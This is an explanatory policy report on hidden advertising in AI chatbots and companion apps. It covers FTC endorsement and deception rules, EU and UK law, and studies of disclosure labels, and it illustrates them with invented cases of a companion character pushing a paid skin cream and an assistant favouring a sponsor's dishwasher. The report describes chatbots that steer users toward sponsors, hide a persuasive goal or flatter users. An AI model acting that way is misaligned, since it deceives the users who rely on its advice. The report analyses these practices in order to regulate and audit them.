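Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this ban, and its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) explains how the ban applies to ads that look like something else. Such an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about what it is or who is behind it, and if the misleading impression is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do. The FTC judges the overall impression the ad gives, and misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. An ad can be deceptive even if every claim it makes about the product is true.

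The policy grew out of older media. In 1968 the FTC considered a newspaper column about local restaurants that read like independent reporting but was advertising, and it wanted the word "ADVERTISEMENT" printed close by. The agency had already warned that some ads copy an article so exactly that even this label would be meaningless. In 2002 its staff extended the principle to search engines, reasoning that people expect results to depend on relevance, not payment. People who ask an assistant for a recommendation probably expect the same.

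A 1976 case against an encyclopedia seller is closer to the problem with companions. Its salespeople got into homes by posing as researchers or delivering gifts. The FTC holds that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A companion that offers sympathy and then sells something is a less clear case, because most of its conversations are not aimed at a sale.

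### Endorsements and material connections

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023, 16 CFR Part 255) apply Section 5 to recommendations. They are the agency's interpretation of that section, not a separate law, so the FTC would still have to show that a particular practice was deceptive.

An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. It can be implicit. A student who is paid to play a new video game on a live stream endorses it just by seeming to enjoy it.

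A material connection is a tie between the endorser and the seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. It can be money, free products, a job or a family relationship. The endorser must disclose it if a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it. The disclosure can leave out details such as the amount, but must tell people enough to judge how much the connection matters.

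The disclosure must also be "clear and conspicuous", which the Guides define as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable. An influencer who names a sponsor only on a profile page does not meet this standard, because people who see the paid posts could easily miss the disclosure.

Two cases from 2020 show how the FTC uses these rules. Teami, which sold "detox" teas, paid well-known influencers, including Cardi B, to promote them on Instagram. Followers could not see that the posts were paid unless they clicked "more", although FTC staff had warned the company about this in 2018. The settlement required Teami to disclose such connections clearly and monitor its endorsers. It also imposed a $15.2 million judgment, equal to the total sales of the challenged products. The FTC agreed to suspend the judgment once Teami paid $1 million, because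 it could not afford the rest. The FTC also sent warning letters to the ten influencers named in the complaint.

LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans and other financial products. It called its information "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased", but according to the FTC, it sold higher rankings to the companies it ranked. Under the FTC's final order, LendEDU paid $350,000 and may not misrepresent how objective its rankings are or how payment affects its content.

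Mondaq points out that LendEDU's list also appeared at the top of Google's results as an unpaid "featured snippet". Google presented the list as an ordinary result even though places on it were for sale, and an assistant that retrieves such a page could do the same.

The FTC had to show only that LendEDU had lied about how it ranked loans, not that it had recommended bad ones. It could bring much the same case against a company that made a promise like OpenAI's "answer independence" and then sold influence over answers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. Both companies settled, however, so the cases show what the FTC is willing to pursue but not what a court would decide.

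### A companion that recommends a skin cream

Suppose Fernway, an invented company, runs a companion app whose most popular character, Orla, appears as a young woman with clear skin. A user mentions that the cold has left her face dry and sore. Orla sympathises, says that she loves Calden's winter cream and that it is the best one for dry skin, and links to it. Calden, also invented, pays Fernway 15 per cent of every sale made through the link, and nobody tells the user about this commission.

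Orla can probably be an endorser even though she does not exist. Under the Guides, an endorser "could be or appear to be" an individual, a group or an institution. In its 2023 notice adopting the Guides, the FTC explained that it meant this wording to cover non-existent entities as well as virtual influencers. Applying it to a chatbot is still an inference, though a small one.

It is less obvious whose opinion Orla is expressing. Under the Guides, an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson is not an endorser, because viewers don't think the praise is his own view. A famous racing driver who praises a brand of tyres is an endorser, because viewers assume he believes what he says. A user who thinks of Orla as a friend would hear her more like the driver. A more sceptical user might take her words as Fernway's opinion, but that is still an endorsement, since Fernway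 is not the advertiser. If Calden ran the app under its own name, Orla would be more like the announcer.

Endorsements must be honest, and an endorser who claims to use a product must use it. Orla cannot use a skin cream because she has no skin. A user might treat "I love it" as a figure of speech, but if Orla said that the cream had cured her own winter rash, the claim would be false even if she disclosed the commission. Her picture could also be a problem, because the Guides forbid using another person's image with an endorsement if it misrepresents something that matters. The FTC's notice gives the example of a person's complexion in an ad for acne treatment. The FTC was thinking of photographs of real people, so extending this rule to a generated face is more speculative.

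The commission is almost certainly a material connection. Under the Guides, a blogger who reviews coffee makers independently but earns a share of sales through affiliate links must disclose this. In another example from the Guides, viewers expect a doctor in a television commercial to be paid, but not to receive a percentage of sales. Fernway could argue that everyone knows free apps have to make money, but it would win only if nearly all its users expected a commission on this kind of advice. That seems unlikely when many of them regard the companion as a friend.

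Disclosure may not be enough if the commission determined which cream Orla recommended. The Guides give the example of a website that ranks headphones. If the site takes money for higher rankings, the rankings are deceptive even if it admits that manufacturers pay it. If it only earns affiliate commissions and they do not affect the order, it can keep the rankings as long as it discloses the commissions.

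By analogy, Fernway could probably rely on a clear disclosure if the model chose the cream without information about who pays. If the system prompt told the model to favour Calden, "the best one for dry skin" would be a paid ranking, and disclosing that Fernway may earn a commission would not make it lawful. A court might disagree, because one recommendation is not quite a ranked list.

Other parts of the FTC's guidance apply if the example changes slightly. The first result below follows long-standing policy on search ads, and the rest are inferences.

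| Change to the example | Closest FTC guidance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Calden's ad is in a box below Orla's reply | Paid search results | Acceptable if the label is clear |
| Fernway secretly owns Calden | A trampoline maker's review site that poses as independent | Deceptive if Orla seems impartial |
| Calden pays Orla to criticise other creams | An exterminator who buys bad reviews of competitors | Not an endorsement, but can still be deceptive |
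| Cosmetics makers pay Orla to suggest skin cream in general, without naming a brand | The definition of "product", which includes an industry | Disclosure probably needed |

Section 5 of the FTC Act can in principle cover paid criticism of rivals and paid promotion of a whole type of product, but the FTC would first have to find out about them.

### Where the disclosure belongs

In a text chat, Fernway should disclose the commission beside the recommendation, where the user will see it without tapping anything. Disclosing it after the user follows the link is too late, because under the 2015 policy a disclosure on the next page does not cure a misleading impression on the first. A disclosure in the app's terms of service, or a truthful answer that Orla gives only when asked whether she is being paid, would fail for the same reason as a disclosure on an influencer's profile page.

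On a voice call, the disclosure has to be audible. The Guides require it in the same medium as the endorsement, at a volume and speed that ordinary people can follow, so a label on the phone's screen does not meet the requirement. If Orla recommends the cream aloud on a video call while the product appears on the screen, Fernway needs both a spoken and a visible disclosure. The simplest spoken disclosure would be for Orla to say, just before recommending the cream, that Fernway earns money if the user buys it.

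The Guides do not specify how often to repeat a disclosure in a relationship that lasts for months. In nearly every case about programme-length television commercials, the FTC required a notice at the beginning and another each time viewers heard how to order. The Guides also say that an obvious commercial in a podcast does not excuse the host from disclosing payment in a later social media post. Both suggest that Orla should repeat the disclosure whenever she brings up the cream again, rather than rely on a single notice at sign-up.

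The FTC also considers who an ad is aimed at. It assesses an ad aimed at older people from their point of view, including those with poor hearing or eyesight, and says that ads addressed to children may need special care. It has not said how it would treat an app aimed at lonely people, but the same reasoning might require Fernway to consider whether someone attached to Orla would understand that her recommendation was advertising.

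### Who would be liable

Nobody can sue Orla, so the endorser's duties would presumably fall on Fernway, which wrote the instructions and receives the commission. Fernway's position is much like that of the headphone website's owner, who is liable under the Guides for selling rankings.

Calden could be liable too. Under the Guides, advertisers should tell endorsers to disclose, monitor whether they do, and act when they don't. Some companies called this monitoring unreasonable, but the FTC disagreed. Monitoring Orla would be harder than reading an influencer's posts, because she may describe the cream differently to each user in private. Calden would probably need to test her regularly or get samples of what she says from Fernway.

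It is harder to say whether the provider of the underlying model would be liable. Advertising agencies and similar intermediaries can be liable for helping to create endorsements they know, or should know, are deceptive. The FTC says this does not include companies that only provide production services. A provider that sells Fernway access to a general-purpose model looks more like a production company, but it would look more like an agency if it helped design the sales pitch.

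### Chatbot rules in the United States

FTC staff applied these principles to chatbots as early as May 2023, in a blog post titled "The Luring Test". The post said that generative AI output should clearly distinguish organic content from paid content, and that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering them towards a product. As a staff post, it does not bind the agency, but the 2015 policy already implies most of what it says.

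The FTC seems unlikely to issue new rules on chatbot advertising soon. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the agency's consumer protection director as saying in January, about its planned rules, that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related." But the FTC does not need a new rule to sue Fernway under Section 5.

The FTC is also studying companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to answer questions about their chatbots, including how the companies make money from engagement. According to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026), the resulting report had not come out by June 2026, but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson expected it to guide both lawmakers and the agency's enforcement.

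State laws on companions have focused mainly on other dangers. California and New York require companies to tell users in some circumstances that a companion is not human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither requirement covers disclosing the commission to Orla's user. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots does cover advertising. It requires these chatbots to identify ads and disclose any sponsorship, and it bars the company from using what someone types to choose which outside product to advertise. If Fernway sold Orla as a form of therapy, it could not use a Utah user's complaint about dry skin to choose an ad.

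The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (Magaziner, 2026), a House bill, is the most detailed federal proposal and would apply to AI services with more than 50,000 monthly users. It would require disclosure when an answer contains an affiliate link, when a business arrangement leads the AI to mention or omit a brand, or when a sponsor has paid for a system prompt, source material or training data. The disclosure would have to be visible without scrolling and remain if the user saved or shared the conversation. A voice assistant could not lower its volume or change its pitch to make the disclosure easier to miss.

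The bill would also forbid companies from instructing their AI to deny a commercial relationship. Companies would have to keep a register of the arrangements that influence answers, and users could ask whether any answer they received was subject to one. Injured users could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, so they would have a reason to sue even over a cheap product.

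The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data or something else of value. It may not cover a company that promotes its own product, because the company exchanges nothing with anyone else. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, although its supporters could reintroduce it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

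The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices outright, so regulators do not have to show that a listed practice affected anyone's decision. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) points to two relevant entries. Point 11 bans hidden paid promotion in editorial content, and point 22 bans businesses from creating the false impression that they are not acting commercially.

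Point 11 was written with newspapers and magazines in mind, and it is unclear whether a private chat counts as editorial content. Point 22 may fit Orla better, because she presents a paid recommendation as friendly advice. Point 11a bans search results that hide payment for a higher ranking, so it would fit a case where someone had asked an assistant to find a cream. Even if none of these points applied, Fernway could still break the directive's general rule against concealing commercial intent.

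The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to label ads and identify who paid for them. It also forbids them to use profiling to target ads at users they know to be minors. But it counts content as an advertisement only if the platform is paid specifically to promote it, so most of these rules do not apply when a brand pays an influencer directly.

Solarova and colleagues tested the effect on TikTok with three pairs of simulated users, each a minor and an adult with the same interests. They classified 7,095 videos collected over 10 days. TikTok did not appear to profile minors for the ads that it sold directly. Other commercial videos, labelled and unlabelled, followed the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than TikTok's own ads followed the adults' interests. Three pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests how a definition based on who gets paid can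 protect children from the less personalised kind of advertising.

Orla might not benefit from this gap, because Fernway is both the platform and the influencer and receives the commission itself. Fernway could instead argue that Orla is not an online platform under the DSA, which defines one as a service that stores its users' information and disseminates it to the public. Because a stand-alone companion app like Orla replies privately, the labelling rules probably do not cover it. They are more likely to cover a chatbot that replies publicly on a social network, as Grok does on X.

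Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it does not require them to say who is paying. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has a similar ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, though it is debatable whether loneliness is a "social situation". Selling someone a pot of cream they don't need is unlikely to count as significant harm, but a hidden commission on a payday loan or a drug might.

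The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the fourth quarter. The Commission has consulted on influencer marketing, addictive design and unfair personalisation, all of which are relevant to AI companions. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal before it changed Fernway's obligations.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans a similar list of practices, including undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The advertising industry's own code requires marketing to be obviously identifiable. The Advertising Standards Authority enforces the code and treats affiliate promotion as advertising. Fernway would probably have to disclose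 the commission in Britain too.

### Political influence that nobody paid for

Suppose Fernway's founder opposes a carbon tax and tells Orla to mention what the tax would cost whenever a user complains about bills. Nobody has paid him and Orla is not selling anything, so there is no advertiser and no material connection. The FTC's 2015 policy and the Guides cover only commercial speech. In 2023 the agency illustrated this limit by explaining that it can act against someone who buys fake followers to impress clients, but not against someone who buys them out of vanity.

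Payment also matters in US election law. Federal rules require a "paid for by" notice on some political ads that a campaign places for a fee on another company's website or app. These rules might apply if a campaign hired Orla, but the founder is not placing anything for a fee. In Britain, the advertising code exempts ads whose main purpose is to influence voters, even when someone has paid for them.

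The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising goes further, covering messages that are designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law and are "normally provided for remuneration or through in-house activities". An instruction from Fernway's founder could be an in-house activity. If so, Orla's remarks about the tax could be political advertising, which must be labelled and name its sponsor. But the regulation exempts political opinions in media under editorial responsibility unless someone has paid for them, and Fernway might claim that exemption, as a newspaper could. The regulation also doesn't specifically address slanted answers in a private chat, so it is uncertain whether it applies to Orla.

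In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory of deception that doesn't depend on whether anyone paid for the influence. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company misleads people about its AI system if it leads them to expect accuracy and neutrality, then secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal. The company could avoid liability by saying clearly that its model puts other objectives ahead of the ones users expect.

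The proposal itself serves political aims. President Trump ordered the FTC to produce it, and in it the FTC (2026) argues that some state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, push companies to alter their models' output, and that federal law overrides those laws. Even in final form, the proposal would only explain how the agency interprets Section 5.

Critics object that the FTC would be regulating political speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, accept that hidden advertising in product advice can be deceptive. But they argue that most AI answers are non-commercial speech by AI developers, and that the FTC has never policed such speech for bias. In 2004 it declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because that would have required evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedias have long promised impartiality too, but the FTC has pursued their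 publishers over sales practices, not bias in their articles.

Szóka and colleagues also cite Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 decision on state social media laws in which the Supreme Court said that governments may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". They argue that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, likewise objects that the proposal would make the FTC an arbiter of accuracy, and warns that the agency could use it to put informal pressure on AI companies. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, is more sympathetic. He thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers have given it unexpected objectives, though he believes other parts of the draft depart from established law.

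The objection is strong when the only evidence is the answers. To judge whether Orla talks too much about the cost of a carbon tax, a regulator would have to decide how much is right, and each new administration might decide differently. The draft acknowledges that the line is hard to draw. Its clearest example of a violation is making a system put a single ideological goal above everything else, and an occasional remark about a tax is much less extreme.

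The objection is weaker when a company makes a specific claim about its own methods. If Fernway advertised that it never instructs Orla to take sides, an investigator could read the system prompt and see that this was false, without taking a position on the tax. The LendEDU case was similar, except that LendEDU was selling its rankings and Fernway's founder has sold nothing. Szóka and colleagues would say that this difference puts his instruction outside the FTC's power. The FTC could reply that it is challenging the advertisement for the app, not Orla's opinions. Even if courts accepted that, a company could avoid such a challenge by making no claim about neutrality.

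## Whether disclosure protects people

The rules on hidden advertising mostly require companies to disclose payments. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that almost every policy on conflicts of interest does the same. The assumption is that people who know about a payment can protect themselves.

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a quiet dishwasher. It recommends the $700 Halden and praises how quiet it is. It adds that the Mirel costs only $520 but that some owners find its controls fiddly. Both brands are invented. Halden pays the operator 8 per cent of each sale, and a small "Sponsored" label appears next to the Halden's name.

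The label protects the shopper only if she sees it, understands that somebody paid, realises that the payment may also explain the remark about the Mirel's controls, and relies on the answer less as a result. Failures at these steps compound. If 60 per cent of users saw the label, 70 per cent of those understood it, half of those realised which remarks the payment might explain, and half of those reduced their reliance on the advice enough, the label would protect about one user in ten.

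### The persuasion knowledge model

The main theory of how disclosure works is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. Over their lives, people learn how sellers operate, for example that a waiter may recommend the dish the kitchen wants to get rid of. But they can use this knowledge only when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper who hears that "some owners find the controls fiddly" will take it as a helpful caution if they think the adviser is impartial, but as a sales tactic if they know the adviser earns $56 on the other machine.

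People can recognise a sales pitch and still be persuaded by it. The shopper might examine the claim more carefully and still buy the Halden. The model also implies that people will struggle with new kinds of advertising, because they learn to recognise tactics from experience. Someone who has ignored banner ads for years has had little practice recognising paid advice inside a friendly answer.

### Labels on articles and posts

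Researchers have tested labels most thoroughly on native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the articles around it. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people read a web page with a sponsored article, whose label varied in wording and position. Only 17 identified the article as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to do so when the label was "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was a phrase such as "brand voice".

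In the second experiment, the researchers tracked readers' eyes. Forty per cent of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90 per cent when it was in the middle and 60 per cent when it was at the bottom. Yet only 17 per cent of readers identified the articles as advertising, so most of those who looked at a label did not take in what it meant.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017), in *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, had 800 American adults read an article about online banking. For most of them, the article was an ad from Bank of America on a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Only 9 per cent of those people recognised it as advertising. Labelling the ad "paid advertisement from" followed by the bank's name, instead of "partner content", multiplied the odds of recognition by 3.66. If 4 readers in 100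 recognised the ad with the "partner content" label, about 13 would recognise it with the more explicit one. Making the label more prominent roughly doubled the odds. These figures may understate recognition, because the question asked about advertising on the page and some readers could have thought it meant banners.

Readers who recognised the ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. Those who recognised it may have been more sceptical to begin with, but such figures give publishers a reason to keep their labels vague. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers toned down their labels after advertisers complained that people recognised the ads too easily. Warning readers about the technique may help, since Amazeen and Muddiman found in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* that an "inoculation" message made readers more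 likely to recognise a native ad.

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which combined 61 papers on television programmes, blogs, games and other media. It expresses each effect as a correlation, where 0 means the disclosure made no difference and 1 or −1 is the strongest possible effect.

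| What the disclosure might change | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 |
| Finding it credible | −0.132 |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 |
| Intending to buy or otherwise support the brand | −0.023 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, people learned something from disclosure and thought slightly less of the brand, but disclosure had no clear effect on what they planned to do.

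When Eisend and colleagues modelled how the effects were linked, people who merely recognised an ad remembered the brand better but liked it about as much. People who understood that the content was meant to persuade them liked the brand less. A shopper who sees a label on the Halden can learn that it is a sponsored product, but she may not realise that the assistant is trying to sell it to her.

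Disclosures helped children and teenagers recognise ads much less than they helped adults. The correlation between disclosure and ad recognition was 0.300 for adults and 0.019 for minors, though the figure for minors is based on only ten estimates. A label that works for adults could therefore do almost nothing on a companion app popular with teenagers.

On social media, a paid post can look like a friend's opinion. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) found that disclosures helped people recognise sponsored Facebook posts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites this study as evidence that disclosure matters when it reveals an intent people did not know about, and adds little when the intent is obvious. This is a reason to expect disclosures to help more in companion apps than in a shop's own chatbot.

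A disclosure can also defend the payment. An influencer might say that sponsors make it possible to keep producing free videos. *Influencer marketing*, an experimental study of this practice, calls it a "sponsorship compensation justification disclosure". Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots can defend sponsorship too. In the labelled condition of the e-book experiment, the models occasionally presented it as a sign of a book's quality.

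### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how disclosure affects advisers and the people they advise. Estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for being accurate. Advisers, who had a better look at the jar, gave them advice. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was high. The advisers with this conflict of interest gave more inflated advice when they knew the estimators had been told about it. The estimators did not discount the advice enough.

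An invented example shows how disclosure can make someone more sceptical of advice but less accurate. Suppose the coins are worth $18. Without disclosure, the adviser says $21, and the estimator takes off $1 and guesses $20. With disclosure, the adviser says $25, and she takes off $4 and guesses $21.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more. They may inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it, or they may feel entitled to push harder because "the audience has been warned". *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both in further experiments.

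Audiences also have trouble correcting for a conflict of interest. To do so, they have to know how far it distorted the advice, which even the adviser may not know. They also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher phone digits tended to guess later dates.

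Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how often disclosure backfires. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports some evidence that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. But it argues that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. A language model earns no commission, and labels barely changed the chatbots' sales tactics in the e-book experiment. But the operator does earn a commission, and if labels reduced Halden's sales, it could rewrite the system prompt to strengthen the pitch. An experiment that keeps the prompt fixed cannot detect such a change.

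Cain also notes that people often feel they should satisfy an interest once someone has openly told them about it. A companion's disclosure could therefore add to the pressure users feel not to disappoint the companion.

### What people prefer is not what protects them

A company could choose its labels by asking users which ones they like. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare ad positions. They took 258 real chatbot conversations, matched each to an ad, and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Each version appeared once without a label and once with the ad marked "Sponsored". University students and researchers then compared two positions at a time and judged, among other things, which ad was easier to notice and which version felt more trustworthy and less manipulative.

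The researchers turned these choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so each would score 0.25 if nobody had a preference. Leaving ties aside, the ratio of two scores gives the odds that people choose one position over the other.

| Position of the ad | Easy to notice, no label | Trustworthy, no label | Easy to notice, labelled | Trustworthy, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
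| Before the answer | 0.802 | 0.117 | 0.605 | 0.162 |
| Early in the answer | 0.046 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| Late in the answer | 0.017 | 0.374 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| After the answer | 0.136 | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.432 |

When the ads had no label, people found the one late in the answer the hardest to notice and the most trustworthy. They chose it over the ad before the answer on trust by about 3.2 to 1, and they also preferred it overall. When the ads were labelled, people preferred the one after the answer. They also rated it the hardest to notice, though only slightly harder than the one late in the answer.

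People have good reason to like unobtrusive ads, which interrupt them less. A labelled ad after the answer also keeps the advertising separate from the advice. But a company that followed these ratings without labelling its ads would put them where users were least likely to notice them.

The ratings are weak evidence of whether labels work. Participants knew that every version contained an ad, had to find it, and were not deciding whether to buy anything. They also compared only positions, so the ratings don't show how a labelled ad differs from an unlabelled one. People asked about ads in general say they want disclosure. In a survey of 48 people described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6 per cent called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable, and the responses suggested that people would tolerate only clearly disclosed ones.

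### Which step fails in a chatbot

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared two disclosures. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

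| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label was easy to see, and 97.8 per cent of the people shown it remembered it. It failed because it gave them no new information. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who read the instructions argued back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them.

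Half of the effect remained after people read the chatbot's instructions. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered, and the chatbot may have looked especially bad because it was told to hide its goal. The researchers warn that people could get used to such a notice, and that it protects nobody if the company lies about the chatbot's instructions.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who didn't see the banner, and thought it less objective. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

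The banner did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot, which may be why the chatbot still influenced them. They may also have believed that flattery works on others but not on themselves. The flattery served no sponsor, but a companion that uses affection to sell things might be just as hard to resist after a warning.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. When the researchers revealed this halfway through, people rated it as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the same point, so something else about the second half could explain the lower ratings.

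The e-book experiment, in which labels and a warning made little difference, is harder to interpret. Everyone in the labelled group had read that the chatbot would promote certain books, so ignorance of the promotion cannot be the whole reason. They may not have connected the promotion to the chatbot's faint praise for the other books. Or perhaps they understood everything but did not mind, since the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average.

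Researchers could learn more by asking people to mark the sentences they think a sponsor influenced. If most people marked the praise for the sponsored book but missed the criticism of its rivals, the problem would be that they don't connect the label to all the text the sponsor influenced.

### Five disclosures for one answer

The operator of the dishwasher assistant could disclose Halden's payment in several ways.

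| Design | What the shopper would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the product | "Sponsored" next to the Halden | Doesn't cover the remark about the Mirel |
| Sentence before the recommendation | "Halden pays us, and we tell this assistant to favour its machines." | She may stop reading it once it is familiar |
| Statement of the commission | "We earn $56 if you buy the Halden and nothing if you buy the Mirel." | Gives the size of the payment but not of the bias |
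| Unsponsored comparison | A second answer, written without the instruction to favour Halden | The operator has to produce it honestly |
| Truthful reply to a question | "Yes, Halden pays us", if she asks | Helps only people who are already suspicious |

None of the experiments above compared all five, so any ranking of them is partly guesswork. The sentence before the recommendation is closest to the notice that halved political persuasion, because it covers the whole answer, including the criticism of the Mirel, and states what the assistant is trying to do. An operator would probably dislike it for the same reason, since people in the political experiment who read the chatbot's instructions also thought worse of the campaign's methods.

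Disclosing the amount of the commission could mislead shoppers. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, most models favoured sponsors about equally whatever the commission. A shopper who read that the operator earned only $2 might conclude that the advice was almost impartial, even though the instruction to favour the sponsor had affected it as much as it would have with a larger commission.

A shopper who can compare the sponsored answer with an unsponsored one sees how they differ, so she doesn't have to guess how much to discount, which is the hardest step. If the unsponsored answer recommends the Mirel and doesn't mention its controls, she has learned a lot. But a model's answers vary, so a single comparison could mislead her. The operator could generate ten unsponsored answers and report, for example, that seven recommended the Mirel.

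Users can get part of this benefit themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short requests that users could add to a question. The most effective request, which asked for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But a table cannot include products the model was given no information about, and users have to know to ask for one.

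Truthful answers to direct questions are a poor substitute for disclosure but a useful addition to it. According to Ai and colleagues, people in Tang and colleagues' advertising chatbot experiment tended to deal with the ads by making requests to the chatbot instead of using the disclosure link. A chatbot that answered honestly would have served them better.

Too much labelling is also a risk, because people could learn to ignore the labels or to distrust accurate information. *Position* (2026), a paper on generative engine optimisation, proposes labelling an answer when its sources carry commercial signals such as affiliate links, but many good product reviews contain such links. The paper recommends testing whether people notice the label, understand the commercial tie and look for alternatives.

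### Voice, long conversations and memory

If the shopper puts her question to a speaker in her kitchen, the operator has to disclose the payment aloud. That stops her from scrolling past the disclosure, but also from looking back at it. There is little evidence on disclosures that use sound. In the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, purely visual disclosures helped people recognise advertising much more than other kinds did, but only five estimates covered the others. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and found no significant difference between formats. They recommend showing a visual disclosure for at least three seconds.

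In a long text conversation, the label soon scrolls out of sight, but the sponsor's instruction still applies. Thirty messages later, the shopper might ask whether the Mirel would fit under her worktop and get a discouraging answer. A permanent banner would stay visible, but the flattery experiment suggests that visibility is not enough. Repeating the disclosure beside each affected answer would make the connection clearer, but she might stop reading it.

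People can also forget a disclosure but remember the recommendation. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure made people better at recognising the brand later. After a month, the shopper may remember that Halden makes quiet dishwashers but forget that she learned it from an ad. The assistant's memory could add to the problem. If it stores the note "interested in Halden" without recording the payment, it may later recommend a Halden oven as if the preference had originally been hers. An operator could prevent this by storing the sponsorship with the note and disclosing it again whenever the note affects an answer.

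## How to audit an assistant for hidden sponsorship

Suppose the dishwasher assistant has no sponsorship label, but a consumer group suspects that Halden is paying its operator. To prove it, the group has to show that the assistant's answers differ from the baseline, that the difference benefits Halden, and that Halden's payment caused it.

The group can often detect a bias towards one brand by asking the assistant questions. If the assistant recommends a Halden dishwasher in 40 per cent of its answers and a good baseline is 20 per cent, something has moved the answers in Halden's favour. That could be payment, but Halden may instead have earned better reviews or rewritten its website to influence AI models, or the operator's staff may have tested dishwashers and liked the Halden best. Any of these could produce the same answers. To show that payment was the cause, the group will usually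 need records that only the operator or Halden holds.

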